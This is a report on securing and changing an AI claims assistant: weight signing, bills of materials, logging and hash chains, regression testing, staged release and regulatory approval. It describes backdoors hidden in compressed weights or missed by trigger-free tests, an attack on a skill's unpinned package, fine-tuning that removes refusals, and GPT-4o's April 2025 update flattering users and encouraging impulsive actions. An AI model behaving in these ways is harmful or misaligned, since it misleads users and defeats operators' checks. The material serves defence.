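Liu and Tsai tested this idea on model compression. A developer may sign the original weights, but many users run a smaller copy made by someone else. If the person who compressed the model signs the copy, the signature shows who made it, but not that it came faithfully from the original. A dishonest person could add a backdoor before signing, and the signature would still be valid. To rule this out, a user has to repeat the compression and compare hashes.

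Researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because the format has no field for details such as the compiler. In a trial on four repositories, the researchers could not reproduce any of the four-bit files from the published details. When they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on a standard PC processor.

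Missing records therefore explain much of the problem, and keeping better ones would take little effort. A single compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms Liu and Tsai tested, and it raised perplexity by only 0.06%. Without an exact match, a checker has to allow for harmless differences, and they estimate that an attacker could use that allowance to hide changes to about 0.2% of the weights.

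### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists software packages and their dependencies. The two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, let programs read and compare these lists.

On 29 July 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the government advice on minimum contents in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It lists 17 fields, including each component's name, version, producer, hash, licence and dependencies. The document applies to AI systems but adds no fields for them. It instead refers readers to guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May, which lists 50 elements in seven groups.

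| Group | Examples of contents | Possible entry for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author and date of the list | The insurer's security team, 1 December |
| System | Components, data flows | Customer messages go to the hosted model |
| Models | Version, hash, parent model | Hash of the indexing model; "unknown" for the hosted model |
| Datasets | Origin, hash, sensitivity | Whatever the models' developers disclose |
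| Infrastructure | Libraries, hardware | The software and servers that run the indexing model |
| Security | Controls, known vulnerabilities | Access rules for the document store |
| Performance | Security tests, uptime | Results of the latest security test |

The G7 guidance is voluntary. Like the eight-nation list of components, it has no separate element for the system prompt, although the insurer could add the prompt as a component of the system. The working group considered an element for how much the system can decide by itself, but left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently.

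An inventory is most useful when somebody discloses a new flaw. If the insurer learns that certain versions of the Transformers library can run an attacker's code, it can search one list instead of asking every engineer. But the list may be wrong. CISA explains that a signature on an SBOM shows who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since, but that confirming it is complete takes separate checks, such as analysing the installed software for unlisted components.

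*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Completeness scores averaged 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. About 20 points came from fields such as the format version, which the tool could always fill in.

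Only 39% of the AIBOMs named a dataset, 17% described technical limitations and 10% covered safety risks. Nearly all had some text in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 had a meaningful description. The researchers generated the AIBOMs themselves, so the figures measure what their tool could extract from public pages, not how many publishers supply an AIBOM, and the tool may have missed some information. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require an AIBOM or equivalent documentation, but for most of these models the insurer would receive an AIBOM with large gaps.

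### Does it behave well?

Model signing does not guarantee that users can trust a model, even if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, because a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned web documents will still sign the resulting model. Google (2025) makes this assumption about the infrastructure but is still wrong to describe signing as a guarantee of trust.

Checking how a supplier compressed a model does not prove that the compressed model is safe. An attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly after compression. An honest supplier may then compress them, and anyone who repeats the process will get the same harmful file. Conversely, a file that nobody can reproduce may work well. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of compressed models that do not work, treats whether a file works and whether anyone can reproduce it as separate questions.

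A supplier could sign its test results too. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes an automatic gate that would admit a model only if it came with verifiable claims about its training and release. Such a gate could require a certain test but could not ensure that the test was a good one. For example, a backdoored model would pass a test that didn't include the backdoor's trigger.

Records help an operator match its test results to the model it is running. If the insurer tested a file last month and the file in use has the same hash, the results still apply because the weights are the same. Without the hash, the insurer would not know which version it had tested.

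### The four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus identify four properties that current AI systems lack. One is verifiability, which means that an outsider can check whether a component is what its producer claims. Outsiders can't do this if nobody can repeat the training.

Versioning lets an operator fix every component at a known version and later restore the same combination. Package managers do this for software with lock files, but no lock file records that the insurer's document lists work only with the indexing model that produced them. The researchers propose a lock file for the whole system, which would also link each adapter to its checkpoint and each prompt to the output format it expects. This file would have revealed that the insurer had changed the indexing model without re-indexing the documents.

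For hosted models, they illustrate the gap with GPT-4's falling score on prime numbers, but wrongly report that customers couldn't choose the older version. For a time, customers could request either of the two snapshots tested by name. The versioning problem becomes unavoidable when the provider retires a snapshot, since the insurer can't keep a copy.

Observability means that an operator can detect a change in behaviour and find the component that caused it. Suppose the insurer re-indexes its documents, tightens a safety filter and edits the system prompt within two weeks, and the answers get worse. The usual monitoring of speed and error messages would not detect the problem, because the assistant still answers every customer promptly.

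Traceability means being able to list everything a component came from and everything made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could produce a full list of them.

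Lineage, the record of what a model was derived from, is more complicated for models than for most software. Developers can merge several checkpoints into one, and a distilled model depends on both its teacher and the examples it learned from. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is no efficient way to tie attestations about training data to the models derived from it.

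Better software alone would not close this gap, because suppliers may want to keep their data secret and disclosing it could expose them to lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that reveal only selected facts about a component's origins, and expect that contracts or regulation may have to require some disclosures.

### Hardware attestation of a running model

The insurer cannot hash a hosted model, because it never receives the file. Some processors allow another check through a trusted execution environment, a protected area that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes the program and signs a statement containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the program also hashes the weights it loads, the statement can cover the model.

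The provider could use this to prove that it is running the same weights as yesterday without revealing them. That would be stronger evidence than a substitution audit based on the model's answers.

The burden falls mainly on the provider, which needs suitable chips on every server. Encrypting the data that moves between them also slows the work. Each update to the serving software produces a new hash, so someone outside the company has to learn what changed and decide whether to accept it. Cesarano and Monperrus consider hardware attestation promising but not yet available at the scale of the largest training runs. Sharif reports in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each answer to a customer in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

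The protection can also fail. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is poorly suited to remote criminals, but a dishonest provider could use it on its own servers.

A genuine attestation also would not show that the software works. In August 2025, a compiler bug made some of Claude's answers worse, and the hardware could have correctly attested the software that contained it.

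### What a log entry must hold

Suppose a customer complains in June that the assistant wrongly refused a hail claim in January. To find out why, the insurer needs a record of everything that shaped that answer.

| Item | Example | Why the insurer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Time, customer's message, photographs | To know what the customer asked |
| Model | Snapshot name | To know which version it requested |
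| System prompt | Version 14 and its hash | To see the instructions then in force |
| Retrieved documents | Two policy passages, with the index version | To check whether the passages were out of date |
| Tool calls | Address and date sent; "no hail" returned | To see what the archive reported that day |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, safety filter version | To rule out a change in configuration |
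| Result | The answer and any action taken | To know what the customer received |

A version number is useful only if the insurer has kept that version. If somebody has overwritten prompt 14, nobody can look up the text the entry refers to. The log also has to include the result of each tool call, because the weather archive may have corrected its data since January.

Staff can use these entries to reconstruct the decision, but they may not be able to repeat it. The provider may have retired the snapshot, and the same model can give different answers to the same request. The log also identifies the model only by the name the insurer used, so it can't prove which weights produced the answer.

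With such entries, the insurer could investigate the three changes it made within two weeks by comparing answers from before and after each one. If the bad answers began with prompt version 15, it would know to examine that change first. Cesarano and Monperrus reported in April 2026 that mainstream serving software did not yet label answers in this way.

### A hash chain with three entries

An employee who has helped a friend make a false claim may want to change the log. A hash chain makes this harder by using each entry's hash to calculate the next entry's hash.

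Real logs use a cryptographic hash of the whole entry. A toy version, which is easier to follow, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in pounds that the assistant recommended, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £412 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2 | £938 | 412 × 7 + 938 = 3,822 | 822 |
| 3 | £655 | 822 × 7 + 655 = 6,409 | 409 |

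The employee changes the second payment to £338. The calculation for entry 2 now gives 3,222, so its hash should be 222, but the log still has 822. If the employee changes that hash to 222, the hash for entry 3 no longer matches, because 222 × 7 + 655 is 2,209, so it should be 209 instead of 409.

Someone with full control of the log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, and the chain would look intact. The insurer should regularly send the latest hash to somebody the employee cannot influence, such as an outside auditor. An auditor who had received the hash 409 would see that the chain now ended in 209.

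The toy formula would be useless in practice because anyone can work out that changing £938 to £1,938 leaves the hash at 822. A cryptographic hash prevents such substitutions.

The hash chain can reveal only changes made after an entry was recorded. It cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start or an event that the software never recorded. An employee can also still delete entries made since the auditor last received a hash.

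### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

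The Act does not list what a log entry must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as facial images. It does not require a hash chain either. An operator could therefore meet the logging duty and still be unable to reconstruct a particular decision.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to postpone the date for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In June, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) still described the Act's parallel transparency obligations as binding "once in effect".

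The claims assistant probably falls outside these duties, even for customers in the EU. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not household claims. If the insurer reused the assistant to help set health insurance prices, the logging duties could apply.

### Storage cost and privacy

Text logs take little space. If the assistant handles a million messages a month and each complete entry takes 30 kilobytes, six months of logs fill about 180 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Agents can produce far more, because each step may send the model the job's whole history again. In a job of 200 steps that each add 5 kilobytes, saving every full request takes about 100 megabytes, while saving each new piece once and referring to it by its hash afterwards takes about 1 megabyte.

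Complete logs are hard to reconcile with privacy. Their entries contain names, addresses and descriptions of losses, all of which an attacker could steal at once. EU and UK data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and sometimes to delete it when a customer asks. But deleting an entry from a simple hash chain would look the same as tampering.

The insurer can avoid this by keeping the text outside the chain and putting only its hash inside. The software should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, since otherwise somebody could guess a customer's address and test the guess against the hash. To delete an entry, the insurer destroys both the text and the random string. The rest of the chain still passes its checks, but nobody can reconstruct the decision the entry recorded.

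The insurer therefore has to decide how long it may need the evidence. Six months would cover the 120 days that payment companies often wait before they judge a fraud model. But a customer in England generally has six years to sue over a broken contract. If the insurer deleted the log after six months, it could not show why its assistant refused the claim.

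## Testing, approving and reversing changes

With good logs, the insurer can work out in April which of its March changes made the assistant worse, but by then customers have received the worse answers. Change control is meant to catch the problem earlier. It starts with a list of the components that staff control and a fixed version of each. Suppose the engineers propose a new indexing model, and this time they remember to re-index the policy documents.

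### Fixed versions and undeclared couplings

An operator pins a component by making the system use one exact version until somebody chooses another. A version label may not be enough for this, because a project's maintainers can move a GitHub tag such as "v1.2" to different code. The attackers who compromised Trivy in March 2026 moved existing tags, according to *Dependency cooldowns*, so a build that requested an old version by its tag could still receive harmful code. Pinning to a hash prevents this because a hash always refers to the same files.

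Pinning also has to cover anything the component installs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration from January 2026 in which a skill's script named a package without giving a version. When a reviewer read the script, the package was harmless or did not yet exist. The attacker later published a malicious version, and the next run installed it, although nobody had changed the skill's files. Pinning the package would have prevented the attack with almost no effort from the skill's author.

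The insurer's list of controlled components might begin like this.

| Component | What pins it | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Document index | Hash and date | The indexing model that built it |
| Indexing model | Hash of the whole folder | Its own tokenizer |
| System prompt | Version number and hash | The language model that staff tested it with |
| Payment software | Hash of the source code | The answer format that the prompt requests |
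| Safety filter | Version and threshold | How often the language model refuses by itself |
| Hosted language model | Snapshot name | The prompt, the payment software and the filter |

As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, ordinary lock files don't record couplings like those in the right-hand column, so no installer will reject an incompatible combination. If a new language model starts giving repair costs as a range, such as "£4,200–£4,800", and the payment software reads only the first number, the insurer will underpay people and no program will report an error. Operators also can't tell from a model's version number whether an update is safe for existing users, because the same update may improve results on one operator's inputs and worsen them on another's.

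A proposal for a change should therefore name every coupling the change affects and state the expected benefit, the tests, how to reverse the change and whether it might need fresh legal approval. The proposal for the new indexing model has to include a new document index, unless the model's developer trained it to produce lists of numbers that remain comparable with the old model's. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites a method for such training, published by Shen and colleagues in 2020, but an insurer that downloads a model can't assume it was trained that way.

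### Comparing two versions case by case

The insurer has a regression set of 1,000 past questions, and staff have agreed what counts as a pass for each. The current assistant passes 950. With the new indexing model and index, it passes 930.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 915 | 35 | 950 |
| Old version fails | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

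An analyst who had only the totals might treat them as two separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000 + 0.93 × 0.07/1,000), or about 0.0106. Dividing the drop of 0.02 by this gives z ≈ 1.9. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the analyst would report that the drop could be due to chance.

But both versions answered the same questions. The 950 cases with the same result under both versions contain no evidence about which version is better. If the two were equally good, the other 50 would split roughly evenly, like 50 coin tosses. They split 35 to 15. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard one for paired data, uses only these cases:

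z = (35 − 15)/√(35 + 15) ≈ 2.8

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 200 comparisons, so the new version is very probably worse on questions of this kind. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies a small correction that lowers z to about 2.7, but the conclusion is the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation where practical. The calculation costs nothing extra, but the insurer has to keep the result of every case, and many teams save only the overall score.

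A small regression set can make the test useless. With 100 cases and the same rate of change, about five results would change. Even if all five got worse, the p-value would be 6%, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way that often.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple measure of how much an update changes. It is the share of cases whose outcome differs between consecutive versions:

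D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a human or authorising an action. If the insurer uses pass and fail as the outcomes, D is 50/1,000, or 5%. A high value is not necessarily bad, since 15 of the 50 changes were improvements. If g records only that the assistant answered, D will be zero even when the new version quotes the wrong excess in every answer. Abbas and colleagues therefore advise operators to score correctness separately.

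A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version loses. In this example, the rate is 35/950, or 3.7%. The update may not have caused all of these flips, because a hosted model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. The insurer should therefore also run the old version twice. If 40 results change between those two runs, a D of 5% shows very little about the update's effect.

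### Regressions that an average hides

If 35 cases had newly failed and 35 had newly passed, the score would have stayed at 95% even though 7% of the results had changed. This problem is familiar in search, the indexing model's task. *RAGFlip* cites research from 2012 showing that average ranking quality can improve while results for individual queries get worse.

An average score also doesn't show where the failures are. If 40 of the 1,000 questions are about floods and the number of passes among them falls from 38 to 28, the overall score drops by one percentage point. But the assistant would fail customers with flood damage 30% of the time, up from 5%.

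The failures also differ in seriousness. Of the 35 new ones, 30 might be clumsy explanations and five might be claims above £5,000 that the assistant no longer sends to a human. Abbas and colleagues propose putting a price on harms that can sensibly be priced, such as wasted staff time, and setting a hard limit on severe ones, so that no number of small improvements can compensate for them. The insurer could decide that a single new failure to refer a large claim blocks the release. To apply that rule, someone has to spend an afternoon reading the 35 cases.

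*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal that reliably predicts which cases a language model update will break, so it is risky to save work by testing only the cases expected to break. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that even confident, correct predictions can become wrong after an update, so high confidence in the old answer is not a safe reason to skip a case. That paper proposes a way of training image classifiers that reduces these "negative flips", though the new model may then learn new categories less well. The insurer might use something similar for its own fraud model, but it can't train the hosted model.

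### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

A regression set can miss a whole kind of behaviour. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes an open-weight language model on old claims letters. The model writes better letters and does well on all 1,000 questions in the regression set, but none of them tests whether it will tell a customer how to make arson look like an electrical fault. The fine-tuned model may no longer refuse such requests, as the original did, even though the letters contain nothing harmful.

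In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused nearly every harmful request in a standard test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, some complied with as many as 85.7% of these requests. In a parallel test, the same amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10%, so an operator that measured only ability might have noticed little.

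Guo and colleagues found that randomly chosen training examples did about as much damage as the few unusual ones earlier researchers had blamed, so screening the examples would not have helped much. They suggest that the fine-tuned model still registers a request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. This fits their finding that the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting each answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut compliance by 50% without changing the weights. LoRA adapters gave some protection with small training sets and less with large ones.

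Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada fine-tuned two small open-weight models on general questions and answers (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). Compliance with unsafe requests rose in every case, and it varied between runs that differed only in the random numbers used in training. In the most extreme example, the model from one run complied with 73% of 440 unsafe requests and the model from another with 82%.

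In a later study from the same institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models for several rounds on tasks with checkable answers. Safety generally worsened in the first two rounds but then recovered. By the last round, the two largest models were about as safe as before training, one of the smaller ones was safer, and only the smallest was worse on average. Some of the apparent decline during training was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge often classed these meaningless replies as unsafe.

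Results for medical models also differ. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test, medical fine-tuning lowered one Qwen3 model's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and another's from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned model did worse than the original model on every safety measure. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved in one medical model and declined in several others.

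Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, but an operator can't tell beforehand whether it will. The developer's safety results describe the model before fine-tuning, so the insurer has to repeat the safety tests on the exact checkpoint it plans to use. Results from an earlier run on the same letters aren't enough, because Fraser's runs differed so much. Staff should also read a sample of the answers to check that the judge is measuring safety and not incoherence.

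### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Somebody has to decide what mixed test results mean. OpenAI made such a decision in April 2025 about an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the decision went wrong.

Most of the evidence favoured release. The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and kept the rest on the old one, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its release process had no test for it,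 and the company decided to launch.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

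In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. OpenAI's choice was partly reasonable, because experienced testers could probably say that almost any update feels slightly off, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch until the testers had worked out what bothered them and somebody had written a test for it.

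The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings to measure success, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in them. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on whether users felt pleased or on tests OpenAI had already thought to write.

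OpenAI tested each change in the update separately, and each looked beneficial. It suspects that the combination caused the problem. An operator therefore has to test the exact combination it will release. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 runs, which is impractical, but leaving out one change at a time takes only ten more runs and may show which one is responsible.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

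The insurer can adopt the main rule without OpenAI's resources. Before the tests begin, it should write down which results block a release and who may overrule them. The engineer who built the change should not approve it, and the approval should cite the hashes of the tested files so that nobody can approve one version and install another.

### Gradual release

The new indexing model can first run on real messages without sending its answers to customers. Staff compare its results with the old version's and investigate the differences. This tests the system on questions missing from the regression set, but it can't show how customers would respond to the new answers.

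The insurer then gives the new version to 1% of customers. At a million messages a month, that is about 330 messages a day. If the new version makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 messages, it would take about nine days to reach a 95% chance that at least one had occurred, and staff would still have to notice it. A full release would have produced about 33 on the first day. The slow release adds about nine days but spares customers most of those mistakes.

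Each customer should stay on one version throughout a conversation, since an answer from one version may refer to a passage that the other never retrieved. Cesarano and Monperrus also point out that the rules for dividing traffic can change which model customers get, even when no model file changes. Those rules should therefore be on the list of controlled components.

Staff should decide in advance what would stop the release, such as one large claim that the assistant fails to refer or a doubling of complaints. Otherwise, engineers who have spent a month on the new version will be tempted to explain away the first bad result. Some mistakes will be discovered too late for any reasonable schedule. If the insurer takes 120 days to learn about a false claim, it can't hold the release at 1% for that long.

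### Why reversal takes more than one old file

If the new version turns out badly and the engineers reinstall the old indexing model, they also need to restore the old index. Leaving the new index in place would recreate the mismatch they caused the first time, with the models the other way round. However, the old index lacks every policy document staff have added since the change. If somebody adjusted the system prompt to suit the passages the new model retrieves, the engineers need to restore the old prompt too.

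The simplest precaution is to keep both indexes and add new documents to each until the trial ends. An index of 100,000 passages, with 1,024 four-byte numbers for each, takes about 400 megabytes, so storing both is not a problem. The insurer should also rehearse the reversal before the release, because a missing file is much easier to deal with when no customers are waiting.

Even a perfect reversal restores only the software and doesn't undo letters already sent or payments already made. If an agent saved notes while running the new version, the old version will read them. Going back may also reopen a security hole that the newer release had closed.

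Another option is to limit the harm quickly while preparing a full reversal, as OpenAI did with its emergency edit to the system prompt. But nobody has had time to test such an edit properly, so it should expire once the old version is back.

### How long to wait before installing a release

Opinions differ on how quickly an operator should install new versions of third-party software. After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI recommended waiting briefly before installing new releases. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, has by default waited three days after a release before proposing it, except for security updates.

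The case for waiting is that other people usually find malicious releases quickly. Of ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 that William Woodruff examined, eight were discovered in less than a week, according to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Woodruff estimated that a cooldown would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 that found the same pattern. In September 2025, harmful versions of the JavaScript packages chalk and debug were available for only about two hours, but those two and about a dozen related packages normally had more than two billion downloads a week in total. Both reviews include only discovered attacks, so they probably overstate the benefit of waiting. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant.

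The main drawback of a dependency cooldown is that it delays urgent repairs. Willison noted in November 2025 that attackers could use a security flaw for as long as the fix is delayed. Readers of *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that attackers can now use language models to turn a published fix into a working attack very quickly. Another replied that most reported flaws don't affect a given system, because its other parts already block the attack.

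Many projects wait far longer than any cooldown. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt security releases.

| Dependabot feature the project used | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Security updates | 73.2 days |
| Routine version updates | 10.4 days |

Among the projects with security updates, 46.9% of the fixes arrived more than 90 days late, probably because Dependabot proposes a routine update when a new version appears but a security update only after someone publishes a formal warning. The comparison is observational, and teams that set up routine updates may simply be more careful. Still, a three-day wait is short compared with a median delay of 73 days. The insurer would do best to use both features, taking routine updates after a few days and announced security fixes immediately.

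Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026, before GitHub made the choice for them. Of the general delays still in use, 64.3% were seven days.

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects to cooldowns on moral grounds, arguing that people who wait rely on others to install the release first and get hacked. According to Brockmeier, Woodruff answers that people who wait rely mostly on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly. This is a good answer for popular packages, but those companies may give less attention to packages with few users.

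Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the package registry holds every new release for a few days before anyone can install it normally. Scanners could inspect the release during that time, and the registry would notify the maintainers, who would learn of any release they hadn't made. Debian already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. Urgent releases in Paterson's queue would get a faster review, but an attacker with a maintainer's stolen password could also call a release urgent. One of Brockmeier's readers suggested requiring a public vulnerability record for a faster release. Anybody can file such a record, but an attacker may not want the attention it brings.

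Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a release's age is weak evidence that it can be trusted, and that operators should judge each release on its behaviour. Sonatype sells a product that does this, but it also accepts a short wait as one layer of protection. The argument is especially strong for model weights, because a model that has been public for a week is hardly safer than a new one. Security companies find many malicious packages within hours by scanning their code, but nobody has a comparably reliable scanner for backdoored weights.

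### When a provider retires a snapshot

Pinning a hosted model only postpones change, because the provider eventually withdraws the snapshot and the insurer has to switch to a replacement even if it fails the insurer's tests. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a lock file can record which version the customer wants, but can't enforce it without a local copy or an independent registry. They suggest contracts that commit the provider to specific snapshots. A large customer might obtain such a contract, or at least a longer period in which both the old and new models are available.

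The insurer also can't return to the old snapshot after the deadline, so it has to finish its gradual release before then. When OpenAI retired three image models in 2026, it gave its customers 182 days' notice. If the insurer had the same notice and its wrong decisions took 120 days to be discovered, it would have to start using the replacement for some of its own customers by day 62 to learn about even the earliest mistakes before the old snapshot stopped working.

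Before the deadline, staff should run the old snapshot on the regression set and on a broad sample of recent questions, and save every answer. The insurer needs these answers to compare the two models case by case, and can't produce them afterwards. It should then retest everything it tuned to the old model, including the prompt, the filter's threshold and the way the payment software parses the answers.

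If the replacement still fails on something important, such as referring large claims, the insurer can move that task into ordinary software, send those customers to staff or try another provider's model. The insurer could also end the forced retirements by running an open-weight model itself, but it would then have to maintain the servers and decide when the model is too old, which is easy to put off when no provider sets a date.

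## When a changed system needs a new approval

If a system had to be assessed before its release, a change to it needs new legal approval when the modified system no longer counts as the one that was assessed.

When deciding whether a changed system needs a new approval, regulators mostly consider how the change affects safety or performance, and some also consider whether the maker planned it. A stricter rule that compared hashes would cancel the approval when someone corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt. Under a looser rule that compared only purposes, a claims-handling assistant could begin to refuse half of all valid claims and still count as the approved system.

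The household claims assistant probably needs no approval under any of the rules below, but three similar systems would come closer to needing it. A software company sells US clinics a triage assistant that reads patients' messages and flags which patients staff should see that day. The insurer adapts its assistant to help set health insurance prices in the EU. A US bank uses an assistant to handle disputed card payments. Each system combines a language model, a document store and a system prompt.

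### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much of the software that helps diagnose or treat patients. Makers usually take one of three routes to market: 510(k) clearance for a device similar to one already on sale, De Novo classification for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, or premarket approval for the riskiest devices. The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every quarter might have to make four submissions a year.

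A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, recommends that a plan have three parts.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Possible entry for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What will change | Fine-tuning every quarter on new messages that doctors have labelled |
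| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release each change | The source of the messages, a separate test set, and a rule that the new version must catch at least 97% of urgent cases |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how the maker will limit the risks | Fewer missed heart attacks, but more healthy people with urgent appointments |

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the maker can then release each listed change without another submission, but only if it follows the plan exactly. If the protocol requires test messages from ten clinics and the maker uses nine, the change falls outside the plan even if the results are excellent. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so a plan could not turn the triage assistant into one that prescribes drugs. According to FDA Law Blog, the agency recommends including only a "limited number"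 of modifications and describing them specifically, so a promise to improve the model whenever necessary would not be enough.

Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans on all three routes. This shows that makers of both low-risk and high-risk devices can get a plan authorised, but it doesn't show how common the plans are or how many the agency has rejected.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

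The provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment before it goes on sale or into use in the EU. The assessment checks the system against the AI Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation continues to use the system.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

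This resembles the FDA's scheme, except that FDA staff read a change control plan before they authorise the device. For most high-risk uses in Annex III, including health insurance pricing, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The insurer could therefore write its own list of planned changes without needing outside approval first, although the authorities could examine it later.

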